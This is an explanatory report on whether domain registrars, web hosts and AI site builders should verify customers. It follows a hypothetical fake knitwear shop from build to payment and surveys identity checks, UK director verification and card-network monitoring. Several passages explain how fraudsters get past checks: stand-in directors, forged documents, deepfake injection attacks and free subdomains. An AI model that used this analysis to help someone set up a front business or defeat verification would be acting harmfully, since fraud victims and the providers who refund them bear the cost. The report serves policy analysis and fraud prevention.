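# Know-your-customer duties for domain registrars, web hosts and AI site builders

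## How a fake business gets online and who deals with its owner

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a firm to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. For business customers, the firm must identify both the company and its owners. Banks and payment firms have had these duties for decades, and lawmakers, courts and industry bodies are now asking whether the firms that put websites online should have them too. These include domain registrars, which sell names such as example.com; hosting providers, which store a site or rent out the server it runs on; and AI site builders, which turn a written request into a working website or app and usually host it.

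Much of the pressure comes from generative AI, which lets one person with no design skill produce a convincing shop, company or news site in minutes. A *synthetic front* is a website or apparent business made largely with generative AI to hide who runs it or what it really does. The frauds behind such fronts are mostly old, but as a security consultant told the reporter McCarty Carino (2026), AI has made them cheaper to run on a broader scale.

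### From idea to first victim

Suppose a fraudster invents Thornby & Daughter, a Yorkshire knitwear workshop, and plans to take card payments before Christmas, send nothing and vanish in January.

The fraudster starts at an AI site builder, typing a description and getting back pages with a silver-haired knitter, a family history and forty product listings. The builder may learn almost nothing about its customer. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a popular builder that let anyone publish a site from a prompt without verifying an email address or phone number, and found two phishing pages made with it in May 2025. According to Norton's *VibeScams*, basic designs are often free while login forms and payment pages usually cost extra, so a fraudster who wants them has to supply a payment card. That gives the builder a little more information, though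 the card may be someone else's. The builder also sees the fraudster's request, which later firms in the chain do not. It could refuse to copy a bank's login page, but a request for a knitwear shop gives it no reason to refuse.

Next the shop needs a domain name. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, describes the process. The person or organisation registering the name (the *registrant*) asks a *registrar* for it. The registrar checks that the name is free and passes the request to the *registry*, which operates the ending (.com, .shop, .de) and keeps the master list of names under it. Some registrants buy instead from a *reseller*, a third party that sells through a registrar. ICANN's contracts cover generic endings such as .com and .shop, while national registries set the rules for country endings such as .de.

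The registrar asks for a name, postal address, email address and phone number. Anyone could once look up these registration data through a public service, WHOIS. DNS Belgium's *Registry-registrar-registrant* explains that a "thick" registry keeps the contact details itself, while a "thin" one, such as that for .com, leaves them with the registrar. According to DNS Belgium, which runs .be, a reseller is bound only by its contract with the registrar, but the registrar remains responsible for the names its reseller sells. A registrar can therefore be responsible for a customer it has never dealt with. It may send a message to the registrant's email address, which shows that the address works but not who reads it. Either the registrar or the registry could refuse the name or suspend it later, and suspension would take down everything at that domain. The fraudster would lose little, since Netcraft's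 *Black Friday Gets a Fakeover* (2024) put the price of a fake shop's domain at a dollar or more.

The site then needs a server. A separate hosting provider typically learns the customer's email address, a means of payment and the network address they log in from. It can inspect the files on its own machines and close the account. Often the site builder or shop platform is also the host. The Chinese e-commerce platform SHOPYY, the subject of that Netcraft study, supplies hosting and arranges domain registration for its shopkeepers, so the fraudster may deal with one firm where an outsider sees three. Fraudsters can also put a *reverse proxy* in front of the host, a service that relays pages to visitors and shows its own network address instead of the server's. Anyone trying to report Thornby & Daughter would then find the proxy company first.

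A fraudster can skip the registrar because many builders and hosts give each customer a free *subdomain*, an address under the provider's own name. A shop might sit at "thornby" followed by the builder's domain. The fraudster never becomes a registrant, so no registrar or registry holds their details. Netcraft notes that a subdomain reveals the tool used, whereas an AI-built site on a custom domain looks like any other. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) lists the attractions for phishers: companies' filters trust the parent name, a valid security certificate is included, and some providers offer AI tools that can produce near-identical copies of a brand's pages.

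That certificate lets the browser encrypt its connection to the site. A certificate authority issues it, and for the ordinary "domain validation" kind the authority learns only that the applicant controls the domain. In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015) explained why Let's Encrypt, the authority run by the organisation he headed, did not want to police its applicants. He argued that authorities cannot see enough of a site's content, which changes faster than certificates do, and that a refused attacker can go to another authority. Let's Encrypt still checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019. *Phishing in the Noise* (Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta, 2026) describes how fraudsters on free subdomains do not need to apply for a certificate, because the provider manages the certificates and often uses one for many customers. Attackers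 can also switch registrars and hosts. This is called *displacement*, in which abuse moves to another supplier, domain ending, place or method after one has tightened its rules.

Nobody will find Thornby & Daughter until the fraudster buys advertisements. McCarty Carino searched Google for the Italian hair-care brand Davines, followed the top sponsored link and came within half a second of paying a shop whose web address had one extra letter. The public can learn little about an advertiser. Silent Push's *GhostVendors Exposed*, an investigation of more than 4,000 fake-shop domains, traced advertisements for cut-price Milwaukee tool chests to a Facebook page called "Millaeke". Five days later the advertisements were gone from Meta's public library, which keeps most advertisements only while their campaign runs.

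Meta can learn much more about an advertiser. PPC Land's *Meta expands advertiser verification for Thailand campaigns* describes a procedure requiring documents that match the organisation's legal name, phone number and address. But Meta does not verify every advertiser. PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams* reports that verified advertisers account for 70 percent of Meta's advertising revenue, with a target of 90 percent by the end of 2026. Horwitz and Tham, working from internal documents, reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to suspected advertisers below that threshold. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view.

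The last step is getting an account to receive the money. Payment firms check a shop before accepting it, a stage called merchant onboarding, and they can refuse the shop or cut it off. A fraudster may still get through. PYMNTS's *AI Fakes the Founder and Keeps the Money* cites a warning from Visa that criminals use AI to forge documents and build identities that pass these checks. Some fraudsters may not need an account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Online Stores Scam Over 850,000 Shoppers* reported that payment pages in the BogusBazaar network of fake shops captured card details even when the payment failed. A thief who wants only card numbers can therefore avoid the payment firm's identity check, which is the most practised in the chain.

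### Registered for harm, or broken into

Thornby & Daughter's domain is *maliciously registered*, meaning that somebody obtained it to do harm. A *compromised* domain belongs to a legitimate owner whose site an attacker has broken into. For example, an attacker might exploit an outdated plug-in on a bakery's site and put a fake bank login in a hidden folder. Checking the registrant wouldn't prevent this, because the baker would truthfully pass any check.

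Most malicious domains seem to be created by attackers rather than compromised, though the exact share depends on the sorting rule. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged and that were first detected between January and May 2026. They counted a domain as compromised if it ranked among the 500,000 most popular sites or was at least three years old when first detected, and assigned the rest to attackers. By this rule, 89.3 percent were attacker-created and 10.7 percent were compromised. The rule is crude, and about 200,000 of the domains assigned to attackers had no usable age. Counting all of these as compromised would cut the attackers' share to 76 percent, which happens to be close to Strutt and Piscitello's estimate that about three quarters of phishing domains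 in recent years were maliciously registered.

Half of the attacker-created domains with a known age were discovered within 60 days of registration, and three in ten within a week. A check at the point of sale also comes before the harm, and few later interventions do.

Some domains don't fit neatly into either kind. Fraudsters buy names that honest owners have let lapse, because search engines still rate them well. BogusBazaar's operators preferred such domains, according to the security firm SRLabs. A registrant check would cover these buyers, but a rule based on domain age could mistake their domains for hacked ones if the old registration date stayed the same after the sale.

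### The kinds of synthetic front

The simplest kind is the phishing page, an imitation of a trusted organisation's site that collects passwords or card numbers. In June 2025 the security firm Proofpoint observed a campaign of nearly 3,500 messages that led to a fake site for the delivery company UPS, built to collect payment and personal data. The pages were on the domain of Lovable, an AI site builder, so the sender did not need a registrar for them. The tool used to build such a page can sometimes be identified. KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a government-impersonation page that still had the tool's default favicon, the small icon in the browser tab, because its maker forgot to replace it.

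Non-delivering shops take customers' money and usually send nothing. Between 18 and 21 November 2024, Netcraft detected more than 9,000 new fake-shop domains hosted through SHOPYY alone. Their operators copied product listings from Amazon, had a language model reword them, and left the instructions to the model on some pages. The instructions asked only for fresh sentence structure and a limit of 500 words, which an honest shopkeeper might also request. ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains* (2026) reported in September that more than 105,000 of that network's copied shops were still active.

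A shop with an invented founder may still deliver goods. In *Visual investigation*, a report for ABC News, Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) found dozens of retailers that used AI images and videos to pose as struggling craftsmen or family businesses. George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps each claimed that its owner was retiring after decades of work and had stock to clear. Denny Svehla, a musician from Illinois, bought caps from such a seller and added a tip, then saw from the tracking that they were coming from mainland China. Aluné claimed to be a New York lamp boutique closing after two decades. It gave an address on one of the city's most expensive streets, but the reporters found no trace of it there. A representative of George's Caps defended the quality of the goods but did not address whether George exists.

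Sham publishers defraud a different victim, the advertiser. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), researchers at the advertising-verification firm DoubleVerify, report in *DV Exclusive* that they uncovered more than 200 sites posing as independent lifestyle blogs, an operation they named AutoBait. The operators had left their prompts readable in the sites' code. They paid about four cents for each AI-made slide, so even a 56-slide article cost under $2.25, and each slide could carry eight advertising banners that refreshed every few seconds. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*, a single group ran the network, and many of its domains had belonged to legitimate owners whose registrations lapsed, including one tied to a financial blogger who had died.

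The last type is the invented company. Reuters' *North Korean cyber spies created U.S. firms to dupe crypto developers* (2025) reported that hackers used fake names to set up Blocknovas LLC in New Mexico and Softglide LLC in New York, then infected job applicants with malware during interviews. Silent Push's *Contagious Interview* says they also used AI to generate profiles of fake employees. Blocknovas gave a South Carolina address that appears on Google Maps as an empty lot. The FBI seized its domain in April 2025. New Mexico's secretary of state said the company's filing complied with state law and the office had no way of knowing about the link to North Korea.

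### Who the customer is, and whether the site is honest

An identity check establishes who the customer is but not whether the website's claims are true, so its effect differs greatly among the five kinds of front.

Phishers and people who run online shops that never deliver depend on anonymity. If a registrar or host demanded proof of identity, these fraudsters would have to give their own and risk arrest, borrow or forge someone else's, or find a provider that did not ask. Each option would add some difficulty or risk, though perhaps not much.

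The firm behind a shop with an invented founder may have no difficulty passing an identity check. The ABC reporters traced sites of this type to generic holding companies and to companies overseas. In *The shopping sites that are misleading customers*, a podcast by the British consumer group Which?, McKoy interviewed the researcher Hannah Walsh, who had ordered clothes from several such boutiques and put her findings to them. Two replied that they were legitimate businesses in the UK. If so, they could quickly give a registrar their company number and go on selling polyester as linen. Identity checks do not address the false fabric claims, the sisters who probably do not exist or the sale clock that resets every day, which are what mislead buyers.

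A check could still help after the fact. The Australian consumer regulator, the ACCC, estimated in *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses* that it had received at least 360 reports about 60 such retailers since the start of 2025. It issued public warnings about four websites, which it alleged were run from overseas, and asked Meta and the shop platform Shopify to act against the operators. A verified name in Shopify's files would give a regulator somebody to pursue, if it could reach them. Even unverified data can be useful. Tribune Chronicle's *Beware of online ads with elaborate back stories* (2026) describes two supposed family boutiques, one claiming a history back to 1972, whose domains had been registered in China only that November.

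Blocknovas is the hardest case because it was a registered company, and a domain registrar that looked it up in New Mexico's company register would have found it. Only a check on the people behind the company might have exposed it, and those people were invented too.

Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024*, from the consultancy where Strutt and Piscitello publish their phishing research, recommends digital identity verification across the domain name, subdomain and hosting industries. Some lawmakers would add AI site builders. Before anyone adopts the proposal, they need to know who would pay for the checks, and whether the checks would reduce the harm or thieves would use other people's names and move to companies that don't check. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) counted nearly 85 million new domains under generic endings in 2025, of which 8.5 million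 had been blocklisted by mid-May 2026. Interisle projects that the true share of malicious registrations is nearer 20 percent. Even at that rate, a universal requirement would mean checking about four other registrations for every malicious one.

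## What an identity check establishes and how it fails

A firm that "verifies" its customers may have sent each of them an email or compared their faces with their passports. The DNS Research Federation's post *Lessons from KYC in Cryptocurrencies* sorts checks into three levels. Basic checks use an email address or phone number, intermediate ones may require a government identity card, and advanced ones add a face scan or video. These levels leave out payment cards and companies, so the scale below has seven levels. Its times and prices are rough because vendors often set their fees by contract.

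| Check | What the customer supplies | Time | Price | Impostor it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Name, address, email and phone number, as typed | Under a second | Almost nothing | Someone who types nonsense |
| Operational verification | A reply to an email or text message | About a minute | Pennies at most | Someone using a mailbox or number they don't control |
| Payment-card match | Card number and billing address, sometimes approval in the bank's app | Seconds | Usually part of the card-processing fee | Someone with a stolen card number and nothing else |
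| Document and selfie | Pictures of an identity document and of the customer's face | A few minutes, longer if staff review them | A fee per check | Someone who knows a victim's details but lacks the document and the face |
| National electronic identity | A login issued by a state or bank | Under a minute for people who have one | Varies by country | Someone without the victim's device and passcode |
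| Company-register lookup | Company name or number | Seconds | Free in the UK; some registers charge | Someone who has invented a company |
| Owners behind the company | Names and documents of the owners, through every layer | Minutes for a one-person firm, possibly weeks for a chain of foreign ones | The dearest, because it takes staff time | Someone who controls a company from behind other names |

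*Validation* compares the customer's entries with each other and with reference lists. The provider learns that the postcode belongs to the town and the phone number has the right number of digits. Thornby & Daughter would pass with any real Yorkshire address.

*Operational verification* shows that somebody reads the mailbox or answers the phone. Since anyone can open a free mailbox in minutes, an email check mostly catches typing errors and people who entered a stranger's address.

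A card payment lets the provider rely on the bank's earlier check of the cardholder's identity. But the bank tells the provider only that the payment went through and, if asked, whether the billing address matches, so the provider still has no confirmed name.

The document and selfie check is the first level of *identity verification*, which establishes that customers are who they say they are. Software reads the document, looks for tampering, and compares the portrait with the selfie. It also runs *liveness detection*, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Some systems also read the chip in a passport, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). Unlike a photograph of a driving licence, the chip's data carry the issuing state's digital signature, which a forger cannot reproduce by imitating the document's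 appearance.

When a customer uses a national electronic identity, such as Denmark's MitID, the provider receives a name that a state or bank has already confirmed, instead of a document. Foreign customers often have no such login, so a provider that sells worldwide needs another method for them.

A register lookup shows that a company exists, but not that the customer works there, since a fraudster could enter a real company's registration number. To check the connection, the provider has to verify a director's identity in person or write to the company's registered address. Even then, the director may be acting for somebody else, which is why banks ask who owns the company.

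### Real documents, wrong people

Many ways to get past these checks involve no forgery. The simplest is to use another person's name where nobody asks for proof. Before the UK began checking company directors, Biometric Update's *UK business registry says yes chef to hundreds of cloned IDs* described how fraudsters had registered companies in the names of well-known chefs, adding letters to the end of Blumenthal and Ottolenghi. Alexis Gauthier, a Michelin-starred chef in London, was surprised that they could use his restaurant's address. A document and selfie check would have made impersonating him much harder, since the fraudster would have needed his passport and face. It would not stop a verified person from giving a company a misleadingly similar name.

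Stand-ins, who pass the check on behalf of someone else, are harder to stop. The document is genuine and the face matches and belongs to a live person, so detection software has no forgery to detect. The British think tank Tax Policy Associates warned in *Companies House is a giant fraud robot* (2023) that the UK's planned identity checks left this "muppet director" fraud open. Its later study, *UK companies with no UK director*, describes muppets as people in the UK whom fraudsters hire through Facebook for a small fee to act for the true owner. A provider could notice the same person fronting forty shops, but a careful fraudster would avoid this by hiring more people.

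Accounts can also change hands. A provider usually checks a customer once, when the account opens, and anyone who later buys or breaks into the account inherits the result. In March 2026, *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) made public a serious example in the UK company register, where someone logged in for their own company could move into another company's record. ACCA, the accountants' professional body, said in *Companies House WebFiling security breach* that the flaw exposed directors' birth dates and home addresses and may have allowed unauthorised filings. The flaw dated from October 2025, when Companies House connected its systems to the government's new login service, so it was present for nearly the first four months of compulsory identity checks.

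A shell company will pass a register lookup. Blocknovas, the North Korean front in New Mexico, had a valid registration, and a fraudster can also fake a financial history. According to Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) to Parliament, the High Court shut down five British companies whose accounts showed turnovers of up to £642 million, although they had no genuine business. The companies had named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge. A web host that looked up one of them would have seen what looked like a large, audited firm.

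### Forged documents and faces

How far AI has changed document forgery is disputed. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the research, argues that generative AI lets people with little skill make convincing fakes. It cites a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide, and US government alerts in 2024 about criminals who used AI to forge driving licences for bank and loan fraud.

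Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, thinks the danger of AI-forged documents may be overestimated. He generated documents with publicly available image models and inspected them as a forensic examiner would. The models copied the general look but not the traces of real manufacture, such as the texture of laser engraving or the glitter of iridescent ink. He also examined samples from two underground sites, OnlyFake and VerifTools, and concluded that both probably paste new names and portraits into templates taken from real documents and use AI only in a minor role. These findings are one expert's judgement of selected examples, made with models available at the start of 2026.

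Both can be right, because a forger who wants a hosting account only has to fool software that checks a phone photo, or a support worker who has never handled a foreign licence, rather than a forensic examiner. Vinogradov points out that people easily spot an odd face because they look at faces all day, but few have as much practice with documents.

The best public measurement of the software comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a contest the US Department of Homeland Security ran in 2025. The department tested seven commercial document checkers on real Maryland and California documents and on fakes that came through its own investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two of the seven met the department's limit on the share of fakes accepted, and one of those two accepted just under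 5.7 percent. The product that rejected the fewest genuine documents rejected 0.6 percent of them but accepted 13.8 percent of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of the fakes, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine document.

An acceptance rate of 5.7 percent would be tolerable if each fraudster tried only once. If attempts were independent, a fraudster would have a 50 percent chance of getting through after about twelve tries, or after about five if the acceptance rate were 13.8 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a bad fake tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason. Still, the figures suggest that a provider should limit retries, though a fraudster can always take a rejected document to another provider.

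Leading academic forgery detectors also struggled to tell genuine identity cards from forged ones in *FantasyID* (2025). The paper used imaginary cards carrying real people's faces. Photographs of the printed cards served as the genuine set, and versions altered digitally with existing generative tools served as the forgeries.

Face matching performed better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers in the same US contest tried 16 products that compare a selfie with a document. Five met all the department's goals, and ten met its looser thresholds. For liveness detection, the department tested six "active" products, which require the customer to do something, and twelve "passive" ones, which do not. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*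 reports that the best let no attack through, but Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports wide differences across the market.

Those liveness tests covered presentation attacks, in which a fraudster holds a photograph, screen or mask up to the camera. In an *injection attack*, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds false video straight into the software, so a system with a perfect score against masks may still fail to detect it. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* notes that two European technical standards now emphasise detecting injection and collecting evidence beyond the face image.

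One defence against a live deepfake is to ask the caller to move. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested random gesture requests in 108 live sessions, some with genuine people and some with real-time face swaps. The requests improved detection overall, but some gestures brought no clear gain, and one did worse against a particular face-swapping tool than asking for no gesture. With so few sessions, the ranking of gestures is provisional. The results are still evidence against choosing gestures by intuition, which the study found vendors often do.

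### Checks on company directors in the UK

Companies House, the UK's company registrar, long published the information founders gave it without verifying it. Its register has included directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) by Spotlight on Corruption, a British anti-corruption charity. A 2023 law introduced identity checks. From 18 November 2025, new directors had to prove their identity before taking up the role, and existing ones had to do so over the following year.

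The law also covers "people with significant control", broadly anyone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. In terms of the ladder, the law adds an identity check to the company register and extends it to owners. A company cannot be formed until its directors have verified their identities, but its owners get another 14 days.

A director can verify their identity with GOV.UK One Login, the government's free login service. Companies House (2025) lists three ways to do this: an app, online security questions, or a visit to a Post Office. The questions are presumably the weakest, since a thief may know the answers. Companies House says the online service accepts a biometric passport from any country, or a British driving licence or residence document. Anyone who passes gets a personal code, which they use to link their verified identity to each company role they hold.

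People can instead verify through an authorised agent, such as an accountant or a company-formation firm. By the end of March 2026 agents had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of the 3.81 million who had received codes. Some agents are dishonest. Companies House lists "complicit" agents and front directors among the common forms of abuse, and by the same date it had suspended 74 agents and removed another 56.

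Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, cites official figures showing that only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of controlling owners had reported a verified identity by the end of June. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1 percent of companies had complied by 11 November. The 12 million appointments in her title are company roles, so the same person can count several times. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controlling owners. Nobody has published how many of these errors were fraud and how many were old addresses or misspelled names.

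All of this measures compliance, and most people who comply are honest. Enforcement has so far caught some honest people too. The first three convictions, in September 2026, brought fines of £80, £166 and £307, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). All three directors had verified their identities by the time they reached court. One had done so on time, and the court fined him for letting an unverified colleague continue to act as a director.

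Some people can still avoid the checks legally. Spotlight on Corruption points out that the government has set no date for extending them to limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies that are controlling shareholders. An owner who wants to avoid being identified can hold a company through another company.

### Deterrence, cost and the trail

An identity check can deter fraudsters who would have to use their own names, raise the cost of each account, and leave a trail for investigators. A false identity affects each of these differently.

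The British checks may have deterred some fraudsters. In the week before the checks became compulsory, Companies House accepted 18,500 changes of director, 68 percent more than at the same time in 2024. Between then and the end of March it received 139,000 applications to close a company, up 24 percent on the same period a year earlier. Some of these applications may have come from fraudsters, but others surely came from owners of dormant companies who decided that the paperwork wasn't worth it.

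New registrations don't clearly show the effect of the checks either. Beauhurst's *New Startup Index H1 2026* (2026) counted 5.7 percent fewer new companies in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the registration fee rose from £50 to £100 in February. According to Your Company Formations (2026), a formation agent, January's registrations were 3.4 percent above the previous January's, with the checks already in force, and February's fell by 10.3 percent. The fee therefore seems a likelier cause of the fall than the checks, although some founders probably hurried to register in January to avoid the increase.

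Deterrence mostly disappears when the identity is false, because the fraudster no longer expects the police to find them. It can also fail when the identity is true, since a company director abroad can pass the check with a genuine passport. Before the checks began, Tax Policy Associates sampled 209,431 active British companies and found that 17.8 percent had no director in the UK. Of these, 1.2 percent had given an address that Companies House later replaced as false, compared with 0.07 percent of companies with at least one UK director. A false address is only one sign of fraud, and the think tank treats its figures as a minimum. It says directors abroad ignore fines and need not fear prosecution, and it predicted that identity checks would push fraudsters towards using them.

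An identity check adds cost even when the fraudster uses a false identity, because somebody has to buy the forged document or pay the stand-in. How much that cost matters depends on how many accounts the fraudster needs. The owner of one fake Christmas shop can afford it. A phisher who uses hundreds of domains needs either hundreds of identities or a provider that lets one identity open hundreds of accounts. The UK's personal code works for any number of companies, so a verified fraudster can add companies without a new identity, but the code also links them all.

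A true identity can lead investigators to an arrest. DNSRF describes a 2023 case in which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance helped investigators identify accounts linked to a branch of Islamic State, which led to arrests in Tajikistan and Turkey. The investigators also had software that traces payments between accounts, so customer records were only part of the reason for their success.

A stolen identity leads investigators first to the victim, who may have to prove their innocence. Companies House says that people whose addresses fraudsters have used can end up with damaged credit ratings and other people's debts. A stand-in is more useful to investigators because they are a real person whom somebody paid. Even an invented customer leaves a payment, a phone number, a network address and an uploaded picture, and these can link accounts held under different names. VerifTools, for instance,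 used a limited set of backgrounds for its fake documents, so a provider that kept the pictures might notice the same background in more than one.

The *Third progress report* describes a case with conspicuous repetition of this sort. Three linked firms helped register more than 11,000 British companies, mainly for clients in China, without running any money-laundering checks. Investigators found that thousands of the companies had no real presence in the UK, and that many shared a single address where the post piled up. Registrars and hosts could search their own customer lists for the same pattern, whether or not the names are real.

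## Customer checks in the payment industry

Payment firms have compared their customers' addresses, owners and bank accounts for years. They have a motive that registrars and hosts lack, because the firm that gave a merchant access to the card networks may have to refund buyers if the merchant takes card payments and sends nothing.

### Applying to accept cards

When a shopper in Leeds pays Thornby & Daughter £80 for a jumper, the shopper's bank (the *issuer*) sends the money through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the shop's bank (the *acquirer*). Many small shops have no direct contract with an acquirer. They sign up with a *payment facilitator*, whose own contract with an acquirer covers many merchants.

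The facilitator asks the fraudster what the shop sells, how much it expects to take each month, where to pay the money, and who directs and owns the business. It looks up the company and verifies the people, much as a host could. It also runs *sanctions screening*, in which software compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with official lists of people and organisations that firms may not deal with. Screening can catch a listed person who uses their own name or a close variant, but it would not have caught the invented founders of Blocknovas.

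The facilitator can also check whether another payment firm has terminated the applicant. Mastercard (2025) describes a shared database, MATCH, in which acquirers record merchants they have terminated for fraud. A listing normally lasts five years, and a merchant who thinks it is wrong usually has to persuade the firm that listed them to remove it. The database depends on the identity check, because a fraudster who applies with a new company and a new front director will not match any listing.

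According to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, Mastercard now requires a scan of every new merchant's website before the first payment, along with a search for signs that the merchant is processing another firm's sales. Because a fraudster could replace the site after the scan, Mastercard (2025) also advises acquirers to revisit newer merchants' sites and compare them with what the merchants said when they applied.

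### Who pays when the shop disappears

In January, Thornby & Daughter's customers ask their banks for their money back. Each bank reverses the payment (a *chargeback*) and recovers the £80 from the acquirer. The acquirer tries to recover it from the shop, but the fraudster has emptied the account, so the acquirer bears the loss. The acquirer still carries this risk when there is a facilitator between it and the shop. *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that the acquirer is responsible for the facilitator and for every merchant the facilitator brings in. The facilitator's contract will normally make it pay first, but the acquirer pays if the facilitator can't.

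Suppose the shop sold 450 jumpers for £36,000, and the acquirer kept half a percent after paying the issuer and the network. The acquirer would earn £180 and could lose £36,000, as much as it earns on £7.2 million of honest sales. The OCC describes the business as high-volume and low-margin, and warns that banks attracted by the fees may underestimate the risk.

Acquirers look beyond identity documents because a fraudster with a genuine passport costs them as much as one with a forged passport. They also estimate the risk that customers won't receive their goods, which is called *underwriting*. For a knitwear company formed in October that expects to take £36,000 in December, the underwriter might ask for suppliers' invoices, proof of stock and earlier sales records, and ask how long delivery usually takes after payment. A fraudster can use AI to forge an invoice, but a record of satisfied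 customers at another payment firm is harder to fake.

The acquirer can also make the merchant share the risk. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of payments for counterfeit goods, found that firms serving high-risk merchants commonly held back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days. Such merchants might pay 10 percent or more of each sale in fees, while a low-risk shop might pay less than 2 percent. A 10 percent reserve on Thornby & Daughter's sales would cover only £3,600 of the loss, but that money would come from the fraudster.

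Card networks also impose their own penalties. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the network passes a complaint about an illegal sale to the merchant's bank, which must investigate. If the bank accepts the complaint but fails to stop the sales, it faces increasing fines. McCoy and colleagues report that a bank that continues to allow them can lose the right to issue merchant accounts.

Liability protects against some frauds better than others. When a page like BogusBazaar's only steals card details, there is no payment to reverse. A buyer who receives a polyester dress instead of a linen one will also find it harder to win a dispute than one who receives nothing.

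### Watching merchants after approval

According to Mastercard's *Merchant Trust Services*, acquirers and payment facilitators have had to open an investigation within 72 hours when signs of a scam reach a set threshold since July 2026. The payment company Checkout.com lists the triggers in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* Some apply only to merchants with less than six months of Mastercard sales and more than 500 transactions a month. These include a combined rate of refunds and chargebacks above 5 percent over 30 days, and two issuers each reporting a payment that the cardholder approved after being tricked.

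Other triggers apply to merchants of any size. For example, the acquirer must investigate a merchant if the share of its payments that issuers approve halves, or drops below 30 percent, over 72 hours in which the merchant attempted more than 25 sales. If the acquirer concludes that the merchant is running a scam, it must stop the merchant's Mastercard payments immediately and add the merchant to MATCH. A merchant that the acquirer clears remains under observation.

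Sellers could previously keep their chargeback rates down by quickly refunding anyone who complained. Counting refunds closes that gap, which may help with the shops that invent a founder and deliver poor goods, because their customers often want refunds. Visa also tightened its rules in April, lowering the level of fraud and disputes at which a merchant breaches its programme from 2.2 percent to 1.5 percent, according to PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* (2026).

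Monitoring could still miss Thornby & Daughter. With 450 sales in December, the shop would be too small for the new-merchant triggers, and customers who ordered Christmas presents might not complain until January, after the fraudster has been paid. Monitoring works best against shops that keep selling for months, so the acquirer has to rely more on underwriting and delayed payouts against a short seasonal fraud.

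### The legal duties

Governments require checks too, mainly to prevent money laundering. In the EU, member states have written a 2015 directive into national law. It requires banks and licensed payment firms to identify a business customer, find the people who own more than 25 percent of it or otherwise control it, establish what the account is for and keep monitoring it. From 10 July 2027 a single regulation will apply directly in every member state, and the ownership threshold will become 25 percent or more. Fraudsters will then gain less by choosing the country with the loosest rules.

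EU payment law has focused on the payer. The second payment services directive made two-step approval standard for online payments, which stops many thieves from using stolen cards but does not show whether the shop is honest. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a new payment services regulation that extends liability for fraud. Under the agreed text, a payment firm must refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as that firm. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up must compensate the payment firms that refunded the victims.

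US banks must collect and verify a new customer's name, address and identification number under rules that followed the Patriot Act of 2001. Since 2018 they have also had to ask companies to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more and one person who runs the business. Banks have little to check the answers against, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its central register. Sanctions law applies to every American company, including registrars and hosts.

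US banking supervisors also expect banks to check the businesses of a payment processor's merchants as well as the processor itself, according to guidance from OCC (2008). The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, says examiners also look at a bank's chargeback trends and the risk profile of its merchants.

### Cutting off spammers' bank accounts

The best-known evidence that payment controls can hurt online fraud comes from a study of spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They traced the addresses to sellers of pills, replica luxury goods and pirated software, bought from them, and identified the bank that received the money for 76 purchases. Only thirteen banks received these payments, and three of them served the sellers behind more than 95 percent of the spam. The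 95 percent figure assumes that each seller used the same bank for all its websites, which the test purchases strongly supported.

Spammers also registered almost 40 percent of their advertised domains with one Russian registrar, NauNet. The researchers still thought banks were the better target because a spammer could replace a domain for less than a dollar, while a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange and few banks would knowingly accept such customers.

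Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The follow-up study partly supports this. Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 orders from 40 networks of sellers and completed 429, with payments going through 30 banks. The Latvian bank DnB Nord dropped nearly all such sellers in February 2011, and sellers made much less use of Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan, after the first study named it. Many moved to other banks in Azerbaijan and Latvia, and later to banks in Mauritius, Georgia and China.

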